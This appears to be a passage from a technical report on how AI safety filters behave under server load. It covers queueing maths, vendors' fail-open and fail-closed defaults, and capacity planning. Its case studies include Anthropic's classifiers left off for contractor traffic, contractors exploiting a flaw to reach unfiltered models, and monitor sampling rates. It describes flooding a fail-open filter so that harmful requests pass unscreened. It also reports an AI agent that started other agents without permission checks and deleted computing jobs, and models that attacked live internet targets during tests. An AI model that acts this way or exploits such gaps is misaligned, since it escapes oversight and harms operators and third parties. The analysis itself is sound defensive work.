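Cancelling late checks helps most in an overload. If work arrives at 105% of the filter's capacity and the server finishes every check, the wait grows by 50 milliseconds per second and passes the 500-millisecond limit after about 10 seconds. From then on, the filter works at full capacity, but almost every verdict arrives too late to use. With cancellation, about 11% of checks are late at the same load.

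Removing late jobs also had a large effect in the simulations in *Heavy traffic analysis for EDF queues with reneging* (2011), where it reduced the amount of work that missed its deadline by a factor of 40 to 50 compared with finishing every job. The simulated servers always took the job with the nearest deadline, so the factor is only a rough guide to what a first-come, first-served filter would gain.

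Retries can make delays worse at a busy filter. A retry is useful when the first attempt failed by chance, for example because of a lost connection, but when a check is late because of a queue, retrying it makes the queue longer. Suppose the gateway retries every late check once, the filter still finishes the original, and retries arrive at random like other checks. A single-server filter that would be 70% busy without retries then settles at about 77%, and the share of late checks doubles from 5% to 10%. A filter that would be 75% busy never settles, because each round of retries makes more checks late until the load exceeds its capacity. A gateway that retries should therefore cancel the original first and stop retrying when the filter is short of capacity.

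### Choosing the limit

The formula also gives the limit needed to hold late checks to a chosen share p:

T = ln(1/p) / (μ(1 − ρ)).

To keep the share of late checks to 0.1%, the single-server filter above needs a time limit of 0.7 seconds at 50% utilisation, 1.2 seconds at 70% and 3.5 seconds at 90%.

Raising the limit from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds adds little or no delay for most users. At 70% utilisation, 95% of checks finish within half a second under either limit. The other 5% of requests wait up to 0.7 seconds longer, and nearly all of them then get a verdict. If the filter cancels late checks, a longer limit also lets more work build up in the queue, so other requests wait a little longer.

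The maximum time limit depends on how long the product can keep users waiting. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends subtracting the time taken by the filter's slow cases from the total time available. If a service promises the first token within 2 seconds and the slowest 1% of checks take 400 milliseconds or more, the model has 1.6 seconds left. If users won't wait as long as the formula requires, changing the timer can't solve the problem, and the filter needs more capacity or less work per check.

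The limit also has to suit the filter. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* reports that a typical check by its gateway's main filter, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, takes about 500 milliseconds. With the table's 500-millisecond limit, many of these checks would be late even without a queue.

### What cloud services do when there is no verdict

Azure OpenAI's fail-open rule covers slow checks. According to Microsoft, a request still completes without content filtering if the filter is "down or otherwise unable to complete the operation in time". Microsoft lists this rule under the case where the filter doesn't run on the completion, which is the model's reply. A late check can therefore leave a reply unscreened, but Microsoft doesn't specify the time limit or say how often this happens.

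The response has HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a monitoring system that counts only failed requests will miss it. However, the response contains an error object with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". The field containing this object is called "content_filter_results" in Microsoft's current overview and "content_filter_result" in its older guide to Foundry Models, so developers should check which name their version returns. Although Azure's filter is fail-open, an application can be fail-closed if it checks for this object before displaying a non-streamed reply and withholds the text when the object is present.

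Model Armor is Google's service for screening prompts and replies. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips this screening and continues with the request if Model Armor doesn't operate in the region, is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or replies. It doesn't mention slow checks separately, so Google's rule is weaker evidence that a queue alone can cause a bypass than Microsoft's rule is.

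Google treats configuration errors differently. In the mode that blocks violations, the platform still reports permission and quota problems, so a customer who exceeds a quota under heavy load gets an error to investigate. A request also fails if it refers to a screening template that doesn't exist in the region handling it. Screening set up for a whole project only inspects traffic by default and doesn't block violations, so customers who use it should check the mode.

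Defaults vary even among companies that sell AI safety tools. According to its *Quickstart*, OpenAI's guardrails library by default treats a check that fails to run as if it had found nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" and gives an invalid model name as an example of a failure. A typo could therefore leave a filter inactive while the application appears to work normally. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

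According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, DefenseClaw, a guardrail for AI agents, has two settings that fail open by default. One applies when the guardrail returns an unusable response, and the other applies when the agent can't reach the guardrail. If an operator makes only the first setting strict, the agent still continues unscreened during an outage.

Failing open under load is also an established practice outside AI. According to open-appsec's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure*, the web firewall lets traffic through by default "in case of load or errors". It waits a total of 3 seconds on each client request and server response.

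### Gateways that let the operator choose

Some gateways let the operator set both the time limit and the failure rule. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway that sends prompts and replies to Amazon's filter. The time limit is 5 seconds by default and can be set from 1 to 30 seconds. If the call fails or times out, the gateway rejects the request with a 503 error, unless the operator has turned on "Fail Open", which lets the text through unmoderated.

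MuleSoft's sample configuration for high availability turns on "Fail Open" and shortens the time limit from the default 5 seconds to 3. If the filter's total response time were exponential with a mean of 1 second, 0.7% of checks would exceed 5 seconds and 5% would exceed 3. An operator who copied the sample would then have about seven times as many late checks, and the gateway would deliver the text unscreened whenever a check was late.

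API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* documents a similar gateway, AISIX, with separate failure settings for prompts and replies. Both fail closed by default. The sample sets a 2-second limit, but an operator can choose to wait indefinitely. Without a limit, no check is late, so a saturated filter causes longer and longer waits instead of letting unscreened text through.

A circuit breaker, a common device in distributed software, stops calls to a failing service for a while so that the service can recover. When that service is a safety filter, a few failures can lead to a longer gap in screening. The plugin described in cdot65's *circuit breaker* stops all calls to the filter for 60 seconds after five consecutive failures and lets every prompt and reply through during that time. It then sends one test request and resumes screening if the request succeeds. At 18 requests per second, five failures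 would leave 1,080 requests unscreened. If timeouts count as failures, a queue could easily trigger the breaker, because consecutive checks wait behind the same backlog. A fail-closed breaker would relieve the filter equally well by rejecting requests for that minute.

### The argument over failing open and failing closed

The main argument for failing open is availability. A service that fails closed works only when both the model and the filter work. If the model is available 99.9% of the time and the filter 99.5%, and they fail independently, the service is available 99.4% of the time. Downtime in a 30-day month rises from 43 minutes for the model alone to more than 4 hours. The tianpan.co post describes a recurring type of incident in which the model is healthy all night, but every request fails for 40 minutes because a safety classifier has timed out. The post names no company and doesn't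 show how common such incidents are.

Late checks can do more harm than outages. If 5% of checks are late, a fail-closed filter rejects those requests, nearly all of which are harmless. These refusals can do harm if people depend on the service for urgent work. They also give the operator a reason to remove the filter, which would leave all traffic unscreened, while letting late requests through would leave only 5% unscreened.

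The argument for failing closed is that a fail-open filter stops protecting users when it is busiest, and nobody may notice because unscreened harmful text looks like any other reply. When a filter fails closed, a rejected user sees an error and can complain or try again. Failing open also weakens the operator's incentive to buy filter capacity, because a shortage causes no visible fault. Some harms are so severe that even a small unscreened share is unacceptable, especially since a person whose request is blocked can resubmit it and may get it through unscreened.

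Much of the disagreement comes down to how rare the harm is and how bad it would be. Let h be the fraction of late requests that the filter would have correctly blocked, D the damage from delivering one of them, and R the cost of rejecting a harmless request. Failing closed is better if

hD > (1 − h)R.

Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 0.7% have late checks and 0.1% are harmful. Failing closed rejects 7,000 requests to stop 7 harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if one harmful reply does at least 999 times as much damage as one needless rejection. If a rejection costs ten cents in lost time and goodwill, the threshold is about $100. An insult in a private chat probably does less damage than that. For help with a biological weapon, the harmful share of requests might be one in a million, which raises the threshold to $100,000, but the possible damage is many orders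 of magnitude greater.

### A rule for each category of harm

Cloudflare's gateway applies this reasoning through its ordinary settings, which let customers set each category of harm to "block", "flag" or "ignore". If the filter gives no answer, the gateway blocks the request when at least one category is on "block". If none is on "block" but some are on "flag", the request goes ahead unevaluated. This rule is sensible because a flagged request would have gone through anyway, so the operator loses only the record of the flag.

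However, one strict category makes the whole request fail closed. If a customer blocks weapons content but only flags elections content, requests about elections will also be rejected whenever the filter is down, because the gateway can't categorize a prompt without the filter's verdict. An operator who wants different rules for different harms needs a separate check for the severe ones, preferably with its own capacity. That check can be small if it covers only a few subjects.

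Instead of rejecting a request or delivering it unscreened, a system can fall back on a check that needs less compute. The tianpan.co post suggests options such as a search for forbidden patterns, a stored verdict for a repeated prompt, or a smaller classifier on the same machine. The fallback must not share the main filter's queue, or it will be late whenever the main filter is.

| What the check is for | What to do if it gives no verdict | Examples |
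|---|---|---|
| Preventing severe or irreversible harm | Withhold the text or stop the action | Instructions for mass-casualty weapons, sexual exploitation of children, an agent's payments |
| Blocking content that does limited harm | Run a cheaper check, and deliver the text if it passes | Insults, profanity |
| Keeping a record | Deliver the text and check it later | Subjects the operator only monitors |

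The row a type of content belongs in can depend on the service. According to the tianpan.co post, a coding assistant whose filter mainly catches accidentally disclosed secrets might reasonably fail open for ten minutes, but a chat service used by children should not. Later checks should run when the filter has spare capacity, because running them at peak load would delay the checks that can still prevent harm.

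### Finding out which rule is in force

Many teams have never chosen a failure rule. According to the tianpan.co post, the rule usually follows from how a programmer handled errors. Code that logs an error and continues is fail-open, and code that turns every error into a refusal is fail-closed. A team can find out which rule its service follows by connecting a test copy to a stand-in filter that never answers, and then to one that answers after the time limit. The two tests may give different results, because software often handles a refused connection and a slow reply in separate places.

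An operator can also count late checks before the filter starts blocking anything. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* describes a monitor mode that lets all traffic through and records what the filter would have done. If a check fails, the record includes a short reason, such as a timeout. After running this mode for a week, including the busiest hours, the operator would know how many requests a fail-closed rule would have rejected only because the check was late.

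The operator should count late checks separately from real violations. In a fail-closed service, both appear as blocked requests, so a filter short of capacity can look like one that is catching more harmful content. API7's latency records label both as "blocked" but include an error type that distinguishes a failed check from a match. For fail-open services, the gateway records the reason for the first bypass on each request, so the operator can calculate the share of requests that went unscreened. Calculating this share every few minutes and comparing it with the filter's utilisation would show whether load is causing the bypasses.

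## Why filters have been switched off: the recorded cases

A fail-open rule can skip a filter automatically. When a person switches a filter off, long queues are only one possible reason. In July 2019 Cloudflare, whose servers protect and speed up other companies' websites, shut down its web firewall worldwide because the firewall had used up its servers' processing capacity. In 2012 Google's Chrome team announced a plan to drop a slow security check from the browser. For eleven months from May 2025, a configuration setting kept Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers from running on conversations with people the company paid for feedback. Of the three companies, only Cloudflare was responding to overload, and its firewall was not part of an AI service.

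### What the queueing explanation predicts

If queueing delay leads operators to switch filters off, the cases should have four features:

1. The filter goes off when the servers are close to full. At low utilisation it hardly affects the wait.
2. The filter adds a lot of work. An overhead of about 1% seldom lengthens waits noticeably.
3. Waits or processor use fall soon after the filter stops.
4. The filter returns once there is enough capacity, because traffic has fallen or the operator has added servers.

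Other explanations can also account for some of these features. Someone who wants to cut costs also has a reason to switch off an expensive filter, and engineers change settings mostly in working hours, when traffic tends to be high. A case with all four features is much harder to explain without a queue. The table shows the pattern to expect from each explanation.

| Reason for switching off | When it happens | Which filters | What brings the filter back |
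|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing delay | At peak load | Those that add much work to busy servers | Lower traffic or more servers |
| Latency on an idle system | At any load | Slow ones, even if they need little processor time | A faster check |
| False positives | After complaints, at any load | Those that block harmless requests | Better accuracy |
| Running cost | When someone reviews spending | Expensive ones | A cheaper filter or a larger budget |
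| Testing | When a test starts | Those that hide what the model can do | The end of the test |
| Misconfiguration | When someone changes or copies a setting | Any | Discovery of the mistake |

### Cloudflare's firewall

Cloudflare's firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and can block those that look like attacks, much as an input filter does for a model. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) gives the sequence of events in UTC.

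| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:42 | An engineer deploys a new firewall rule |
| 13:45 | The first alert goes out |
| 14:00 | The team identifies the firewall as the cause |
| 14:02 | Someone proposes shutting it down worldwide |
| 14:07 | A team member shuts it down |
| 14:09 | Traffic and processor use return to expected levels |
| 14:52 | The firewall is back on worldwide |

Cloudflare deployed the rule in "simulate" mode, its version of a shadow deployment. The servers still ran the rule in full, so it could overload them even though it offered no protection yet.

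The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that made the software try a huge number of possible matches. Graham-Cumming counts the steps for a simplified version of the pattern. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, and the count rises to 33 with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. These counts all fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the sign. By that formula, a text with 1,000 of them would take about a million steps.

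In queueing terms, the service time rose while the arrival rate stayed the same. During the outage, a colleague told Graham-Cumming that the company had lost 80% of its traffic. If the processors were running at full capacity but completing only a fifth of the usual requests, each request took at least five times its usual processor time, an overhead of at least 400%. The estimate is rough because visitors who gave up also reduced the traffic.

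The case clearly has two of the four features. The filter was using a very large amount of processor time, and the load returned to normal two minutes after the filter stopped.

The timing fits less well, because the processors were nearly 100% busy even though traffic hadn't grown. The rule exhausted them worldwide, including where it was night, which a daily peak in traffic wouldn't do. The outage is therefore good evidence that operators will drop a filter to end an overload, but not that they do so when load grows gradually.

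The timing of the filter's return doesn't fit the explanation either. Cloudflare had its capacity back by 14:09 but left the firewall off for another 43 minutes while engineers confirmed the cause and tested the fix in one city, after removing paying customers' traffic from the test. The servers already had room for a normal filter, so the engineers were waiting for one that was safe to run. Cloudflare's other protections kept working throughout.

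An effort to save processor time did contribute to the outage. Weeks earlier, engineers had reorganised the firewall's code partly for that reason, and in doing so mistakenly removed a protection that would have helped prevent a regular expression from using too much processor time. Trying to reduce the processor time a filter uses can therefore lead to its shutdown in a way that the four predictions miss, although the decisive step in this case was an accident.

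The way Cloudflare released and withdrew rules made the damage worse. It released most software in stages over hours or days, starting with its own employees and then small groups of customers. Firewall rules skipped those stages because they had to counter new attacks quickly, and a change typically reached every machine within seconds. Automated tests checked what the rule blocked but not how much processor time it used. The normal procedure for withdrawing the rule required running the complete build twice, which took too long, so the team shut down the whole firewall instead. Even that took five minutes, partly because the engineers' login system was down.

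A faulty update could overload an AI service in much the same way. If it made the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flag every request, the second-stage classifier would add about 15% to the model's work. If that classifier shared the model's servers, any pool above about 87% utilisation would become overloaded without any increase in traffic.

### Chrome's certificate checks

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that links its name to its encryption key. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires. In 2012 the major desktop browsers checked for revocation by contacting a server run by the issuer. The check delayed page loading, and it failed open, meaning that the browser accepted the certificate if the server didn't answer.

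ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a member of the Chrome team, announced a plan to disable Chrome's online certificate revocation checks. Successful checks took a median of about 300 milliseconds and an average of nearly a second.

These figures measure latency, the total time from question to answer, and don't show how much of it was spent in a queue. The mean is about three times the median, so a minority of checks must have taken much longer than the rest. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed delays, about 1% of checks would have taken more than 10 seconds. Overloaded servers could cause such delays, but so could lost packets or a long network route. A comparison of busy and quiet hours would help separate these causes, but ImperialViolet doesn't report one.

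The location of the checks is stronger evidence against the queueing explanation. They ran on the issuers' servers, so dropping them wouldn't have relieved any overload on Google's own. They also didn't come back when traffic fell. According to ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Chrome had by then gone a couple of years without making them by default in most cases.

The main objection was that the checks didn't stop attacks, not that they were slow. An attacker who can intercept a connection to a website can usually also block the check, and a browser that fails open then accepts the revoked certificate. ImperialViolet compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks also harmed privacy by revealing to the issuer which sites a person was visiting. A delay of 300 milliseconds might be acceptable if the check stopped attacks.

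Fear of deliberate overload was, however, one of several reasons for browsers to fail open, and failing open made the checks useless enough to drop. A browser that failed closed would reject a revoked certificate even if an attacker blocked the check. But the 2014 post argues that this would make the issuers' servers an attractive target, since anyone who flooded one with traffic could make many websites unreachable, and that issuers probably could not afford to withstand such attacks. The other reasons it gives are ordinary network errors and hotel networks that block the checks until a guest logs in.

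The same weakness could affect an AI filter that fails open when a check is late. In the earlier example of a single-server filter with a 500-millisecond limit, an attacker who sends five extra requests per second raises utilisation from 70% to 95% and the share of late checks from 5% to 61%. A harmful request sent during the attack is more likely than not to go through unscreened.

The value of a fail-open check therefore depends on whether an attacker can make it fail. ImperialViolet still recommends online checks for signed programs and documents that people might receive by email. To get past those checks, the sender would also have to intercept the recipient's network traffic, which is much harder than sending an email.

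Chrome replaced the online checks with a much smaller check against a list of important revocations, which Google compiles daily and sends to browsers through Chrome's update system. The browser therefore doesn't have to ask a server during each connection. An attacker can defeat the list only by blocking updates continuously from the time of the revocation. Google accepted an incomplete list that can't cope with large numbers of revocations in exchange for a check that is faster and harder to block.

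### Anthropic's missing classifiers

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the replies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic failed to run its blocking classifiers for biological weapons on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. The company had first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025. Between those dates, about 50,000 people, hired and vetted by outside vendors, produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

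Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web and thezvi (2026), in the detailed commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, both say that a flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. Another commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), describes the flag as a switch for internal testing. The difference could matter because testing is a separate motive for turning filters off. None of these accounts mentions a shortage of computing power.

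The case has none of the features that the queueing explanation predicts. The classifiers were missing from the day Anthropic introduced them and stayed off for eleven months, through quiet periods as well as busy ones.

The classifiers would probably also have added little work. The exchanges averaged about 4.6 per second. If each took 0.4 GPU-seconds, as in an earlier example, classifiers with an overhead of 23.7% would have needed less than half a GPU. Even if real exchanges took a hundred times as much computation, leaving the classifiers out would have saved fewer than 50 GPUs across the whole programme.

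Anthropic also didn't know about the gap when it published its previous risk report in February 2026, so the gap probably wasn't a deliberate attempt to relieve a queue. Someone might have chosen the setting to save computing power without telling the risk team, but nothing in the published accounts indicates this.

The loss of logging helps explain why the gap lasted so long. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the flag also stopped the system from recording which conversations the classifiers would have flagged. If only the blocking had been off, suspicious conversations would still have reached reviewers. Anthropic's gap lasted about 10,000 times as long as Cloudflare's 45-minute shutdown, which everyone at Cloudflare who needed to know about it knew about at once.

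Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. The Next Web reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the human participants had written, and that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same systems. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers, and the remaining 62 came from neither source. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

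The result is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic also acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone seeking a biological weapon could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like ordinary red-teaming.

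Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that there are more likely to be similar problems it doesn't know about.

Two other failures in the same report also show that a protection can be off for reasons unrelated to load, though neither involved a safety filter on prompts or replies. In the first, according to thezvi, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. In the second, old instructions caused an AI agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found out only after one of those agents had deleted a large number of computing jobs, according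 to ai.rud.is.

Misconfiguration is thus the best-supported explanation for the longest gap in an AI filter's coverage among these cases. The frequency of such mistakes across the industry is unknown. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

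### Filters that block harmless requests

A filter that blocks legitimate questions gives users a reason to want it removed, even if it adds no delay. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with strict biology filters, which thezvi calls "draconian". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later consulted experts, rewrote its definitions of allowed and forbidden content, and retrained the classifier. The new version triggers on many fewer harmless biology requests, and Anthropic verified that it still generally triggers on harmful ones and on research that could be misused.

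Anthropic narrowed this filter and kept it running. That fits the false-positive explanation, because better accuracy removes the reason for complaint. Narrowing the filter would not have fixed a queueing problem, because a classifier that blocks fewer requests still has to read all of them. Narrowing can also increase the total load, since the model has to answer requests that the filter used to stop.

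Companies can also exempt particular users. Under its plan for AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections for its more capable models, Anthropic lets some users access models without these classifiers' restrictions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as its Fable 5 but less extensive blocking, and only invited organisations can use it. In both cases, the strictness of the filters depends on who sent the request, not on how busy the servers are.

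For a modern filter, false positives are likely to annoy users more than queueing does. In the earlier pool of 100 servers at 90% utilisation, a filter with 1% overhead adds about 0.06 seconds to the mean wait if requests take 10 seconds, which nobody would notice. A biologist whose question is wrongly blocked gets no answer, however busy the servers are. Queueing matters more when a filter uses a lot of compute on nearly full servers, because the delay then affects everyone.

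### Filters turned off for tests

Testers sometimes need to know what a model can do without safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested several models on a cybersecurity challenge. Mythos 5 ran without its normal safeguards and with internet access. ai.rud.is reports that, in 10 of 122 runs, models acted against real targets on the live internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, whose cybersecurity classifiers were also off.

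Testers switched off the filters here to measure what the model could do. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would make a capable model look harmless, so testers remove it even if it uses little processor time. The filter should come back on when the test ends, whether or not the servers are busy. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, after the incidents the company asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

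Legitimate exceptions of this kind can also lead to accidental ones. Once an engineer builds a way to run a model without its filter, other people can misapply or exploit it. In the contractor case, a flag meant for internal use ended up covering 50,000 outsiders.

A second incident on the same platforms resulted from a flaw rather than a mistaken flag. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited the flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

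thezvi draws a practical conclusion from these failures: a person who says they got past the classifiers may have found a route where the classifiers don't run, rather than a clever prompt that fools them. An investigator should therefore check whether the filter processed the request at all before trying to work out how the prompt defeated it.

### Saving money

Cost is closely related to load, because an operator with a larger budget can buy enough servers to run the filter. The timing of reduced screening still distinguishes the two motives, since a company that wants to save money has a reason to reduce screening all day, while one with a queue needs to reduce it only at the peak.

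One of the monitors Anthropic runs on its own staff's AI use covers 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, according to ai.rud.is. These monitors read text after the event and can't block it, so they are not safety filters. But like filters, they use computing power on every conversation they read, so reading only a sample reduces the load.

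The saving reduces the chance of detecting an incident. If an incident involves 100 requests and the monitor samples each one independently at 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of sampling at least one. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic sampled at this rate, as ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced models as agents.

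Cost is a plausible reason for such low rates, but the accounts of the system don't state a reason. The sampling is also a standing policy, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic reduces monitoring when its servers are busy.

### Load as a reason in AI services

None of these cases involves an AI company that switched off a filter because its servers were overloaded. The closest example is Cloudflare's firewall, where a defect caused the overload.

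For AI services, the evidence linking load to reduced screening comes from documentation and advice. Microsoft's rule for Azure OpenAI lets a request through unfiltered if the filter can't finish in time, and AWS advises customers who exceed its limits to run fewer checks. These documents show that delay or load can reduce screening, but they don't record a case where it did.

The warnings from NHIMG and the tianpan.co post are practitioners' assertions. They may rest on experience, but neither names a company or gives a date, so nobody else can check them against the four predictions.

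The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such switch-offs are rare. An operator who turned off a filter for an hour at peak load would leave few traces that outsiders could see, and users would notice only that the service had become faster. Cloudflare had to explain an outage that all its customers had experienced, while Anthropic chose to disclose a gap that outsiders might never have discovered. A company whose short, deliberate bypass worked would have no outage to explain and little reason to disclose the bypass voluntarily.

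### Checking a new case against the logs

Someone with access to a service's records can test the queueing explanation directly. They need the times when the filter was switched off and on, the utilisation of the servers that ran it, and the waiting times before and after each change.

Suppose that utilisation is above 90% for 5% of the week, and that a team switched its filter off six times in a year, four of them during those hours. If the timing were unrelated to load, the probability of at least four of the six falling in those hours would be less than one in 10,000.

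That calculation treats every hour as equally likely, but engineers seldom change settings at night. A better comparison is with the same team's other configuration changes. If 20% of those also fall in the busiest hours, the probability of at least four coincidences rises to about 1.7%. The pattern still suggests a link with load, but much less strongly.

The investigator should then check whether the filter caused the delay. If it ran on separate servers with plenty of spare capacity, switching it off couldn't have shortened the model's queue. If waits fell by half a second at every level of load, the filter itself was slow. A queue would produce a reduction of several seconds at the peak and almost none at night.

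How long the filter stayed off is harder to interpret. A team that turns it off to relieve a peak could turn it back on that evening, so a filter that stays off through a week of quiet nights doesn't fit the fourth prediction. But the team may have acted because of the queue and then forgotten to turn the filter back on. To tell this apart from a decision to remove the filter permanently, the investigator needs the reason people gave at the time, in an incident ticket or a message, and should ask whether anyone was responsible for turning it back on.

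## How much spare capacity to hold

Headroom is capacity that an operator deliberately leaves idle on average to absorb bursts, broken servers and growth. With too little, requests wait and checks run late at the peak. With too much, the operator pays for GPUs that do nothing. An operator can work out the amount in four steps:

1. Choose the longest acceptable wait for the model and the largest acceptable unscreened share.
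2. Measure the load in the busiest few minutes, with the filter on.
3. Convert each target into a utilisation ceiling, the highest utilisation at which the service still meets the target.
4. Add servers to cover failures and growth.

### The ceiling for a pool that the model and filter share

For one server with random arrivals, keeping the mean wait to at most w service times requires a utilisation of at most w/(1 + w). A target of four service times gives a ceiling of 80%. For a pool of servers, the operator finds the ceiling by raising the load in the Erlang C formula until the mean wait reaches the target.

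A large pool can meet its delay target until it is almost full, which leaves little room for error, so some planners add a fixed cap. *inference-fleet-sim* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source planning tool that caps every pool at 85%. Their companion paper, *FleetOpt* (2026), counts each place in a GPU's batch as a server, so even a small fleet has hundreds of servers and almost no request has to wait. The cap then determines how many GPUs the operator buys. Chen and colleagues include it to keep their queueing model stable, so 85% is a convention and not a measured safety limit.

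A filter on the model's servers multiplies utilisation by 1 + f, so the utilisation before the operator adds it must satisfy

ρ ≤ target / (1 + f).

With a target of 85%, the model's own work can fill 84% of the pool if f is 1%, 71% if f is 19%, and 69% if f is 23.7%. If the measured load already includes the filter, the operator should compare it directly with the target, because dividing the target by 1 + f would count the filter twice.

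### The ceiling for a separate filter pool

A filter with its own servers needs a ceiling based on late checks. Let ε be the largest acceptable share of late checks, μ the number of checks one server can finish per second, and T the time limit. Solving the earlier formula for late checks gives, for one server,

ρ ≤ 1 − ln(1/ε) / (μT).

If ε is 0.1%, ln(1/ε) is 6.9. A server whose checks take 50 milliseconds on average can run at up to 31% utilisation with a 500-millisecond limit and up to 83% with a 2-second limit. If the limit is below 345 milliseconds, the ceiling is negative because more than 0.1% of checks would exceed the limit even on an idle server, so buying more servers can't solve the problem.

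In a fail-open service, ε has to be smaller than the acceptable unscreened share, because crashes also let text through unscreened. Reserving half of a 0.1% allowance for crashes lowers the 31% ceiling to 24%. Agents need a much smaller ε. If a task involves 20 checks and at most 0.1% of tasks may have a late one, ε is about 0.005%, and the ceiling falls to 1% with the 500-millisecond limit and to 75% with the 2-second limit. The same formula applies in a fail-closed service, but there ε is the share of requests rejected because their checks were late.

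Sharing a queue among several filter servers raises the ceiling considerably. The table keeps ε at 0.1% and the mean check at 50 milliseconds.

| Time limit | One server | Two servers | Ten servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 31% | 62% | 92% |
| 2 s | 83% | 91% | 98% |

Ten servers in one pool with a 500-millisecond limit can run closer to full load than a single server with a 2-second limit. But if a pool of ten running at 92% loses a server, the other nine will have more work than they can handle.

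### The square-root staffing rule

Headroom grows more slowly than the pool it protects. The standard rule is

s = a + β√a,

where s is the number of servers, a is the load (the average number of servers the work keeps busy), and β is a number the operator chooses. The load fluctuates by about √a, so β measures the spare capacity in units of a typical fluctuation.

The mathematics behind the rule comes from Halfin and Whitt's *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers* (1981). Earlier theorems about busy multi-server queues either fixed the number of servers while utilisation approached 100%, so that almost every customer had to wait, or fixed utilisation below 100% while the number of servers grew, so that almost nobody did. Real services are usually somewhere in between. Halfin and Whitt let the number of servers grow and utilisation approach 100% together, at rates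 that kept the probability of finding every server busy constant. In their numerical comparisons, this gave a better approximation at typical loads than the earlier theorems.

van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in many-server queueing systems*, give the resulting probability of waiting:

P(wait) ≈ 1 / (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. If the operator wants only 1% of requests to wait, β is about 2.4.

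| Load (servers kept busy) | Spare servers | Total | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| 100 | 24 | 124 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 76 | 1,076 | 93% |

The rule is accurate even for small pools. The exact Erlang C formula gives 19 servers for a load of 10 and 125 for a load of 100, one more than the rule gives in each case.

The rule also gives the extra headroom needed when a filter runs on shared servers. With f at 23.7%, a load of 100 becomes 123.7, and the pool needs 151 servers instead of 124. About 24 of the 27 extra servers run the filter, and only about 3 are additional headroom.

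The square root applies only when requests arrive independently, and they don't when a news event sends many users to the service at once. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues give a more general rule that replaces √a with the actual standard deviation of demand. Suppose the forecast for a load of 1,000 has a standard error of 5%, or 50 servers. Combining this with the random fluctuation of about 32 gives a standard deviation of 59. With the same β, the service then needs 1,141 servers and runs at 88% utilisation instead of 93%.

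### Room for failures

If one of ten replicas (identical copies of the model on separate servers) fails in a pool at 85% utilisation, the other nine take over its work and run at 94%. By the Erlang C formula, the mean wait rises from 0.35 to 1.6 service times. If the ten are filter servers with 50-millisecond checks and a 500-millisecond limit, the share of late checks rises from 0.01% to 1.1%. With a fail-open rule, one broken server therefore increases the unscreened share about a hundredfold, although the filter is still running.

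To stay below a utilization ceiling U after losing one of n servers, a pool must normally run below U(n − 1)/n. With a ceiling of 85%, this limit is 42.5% for two servers, 76.5% for ten and 84% for a hundred.

Chen and colleagues keep this allowance separate from the utilisation cap. They estimate availability, the fraction of servers working at any time, as

A = 1 / (1 + failures per server per day × days to repair),

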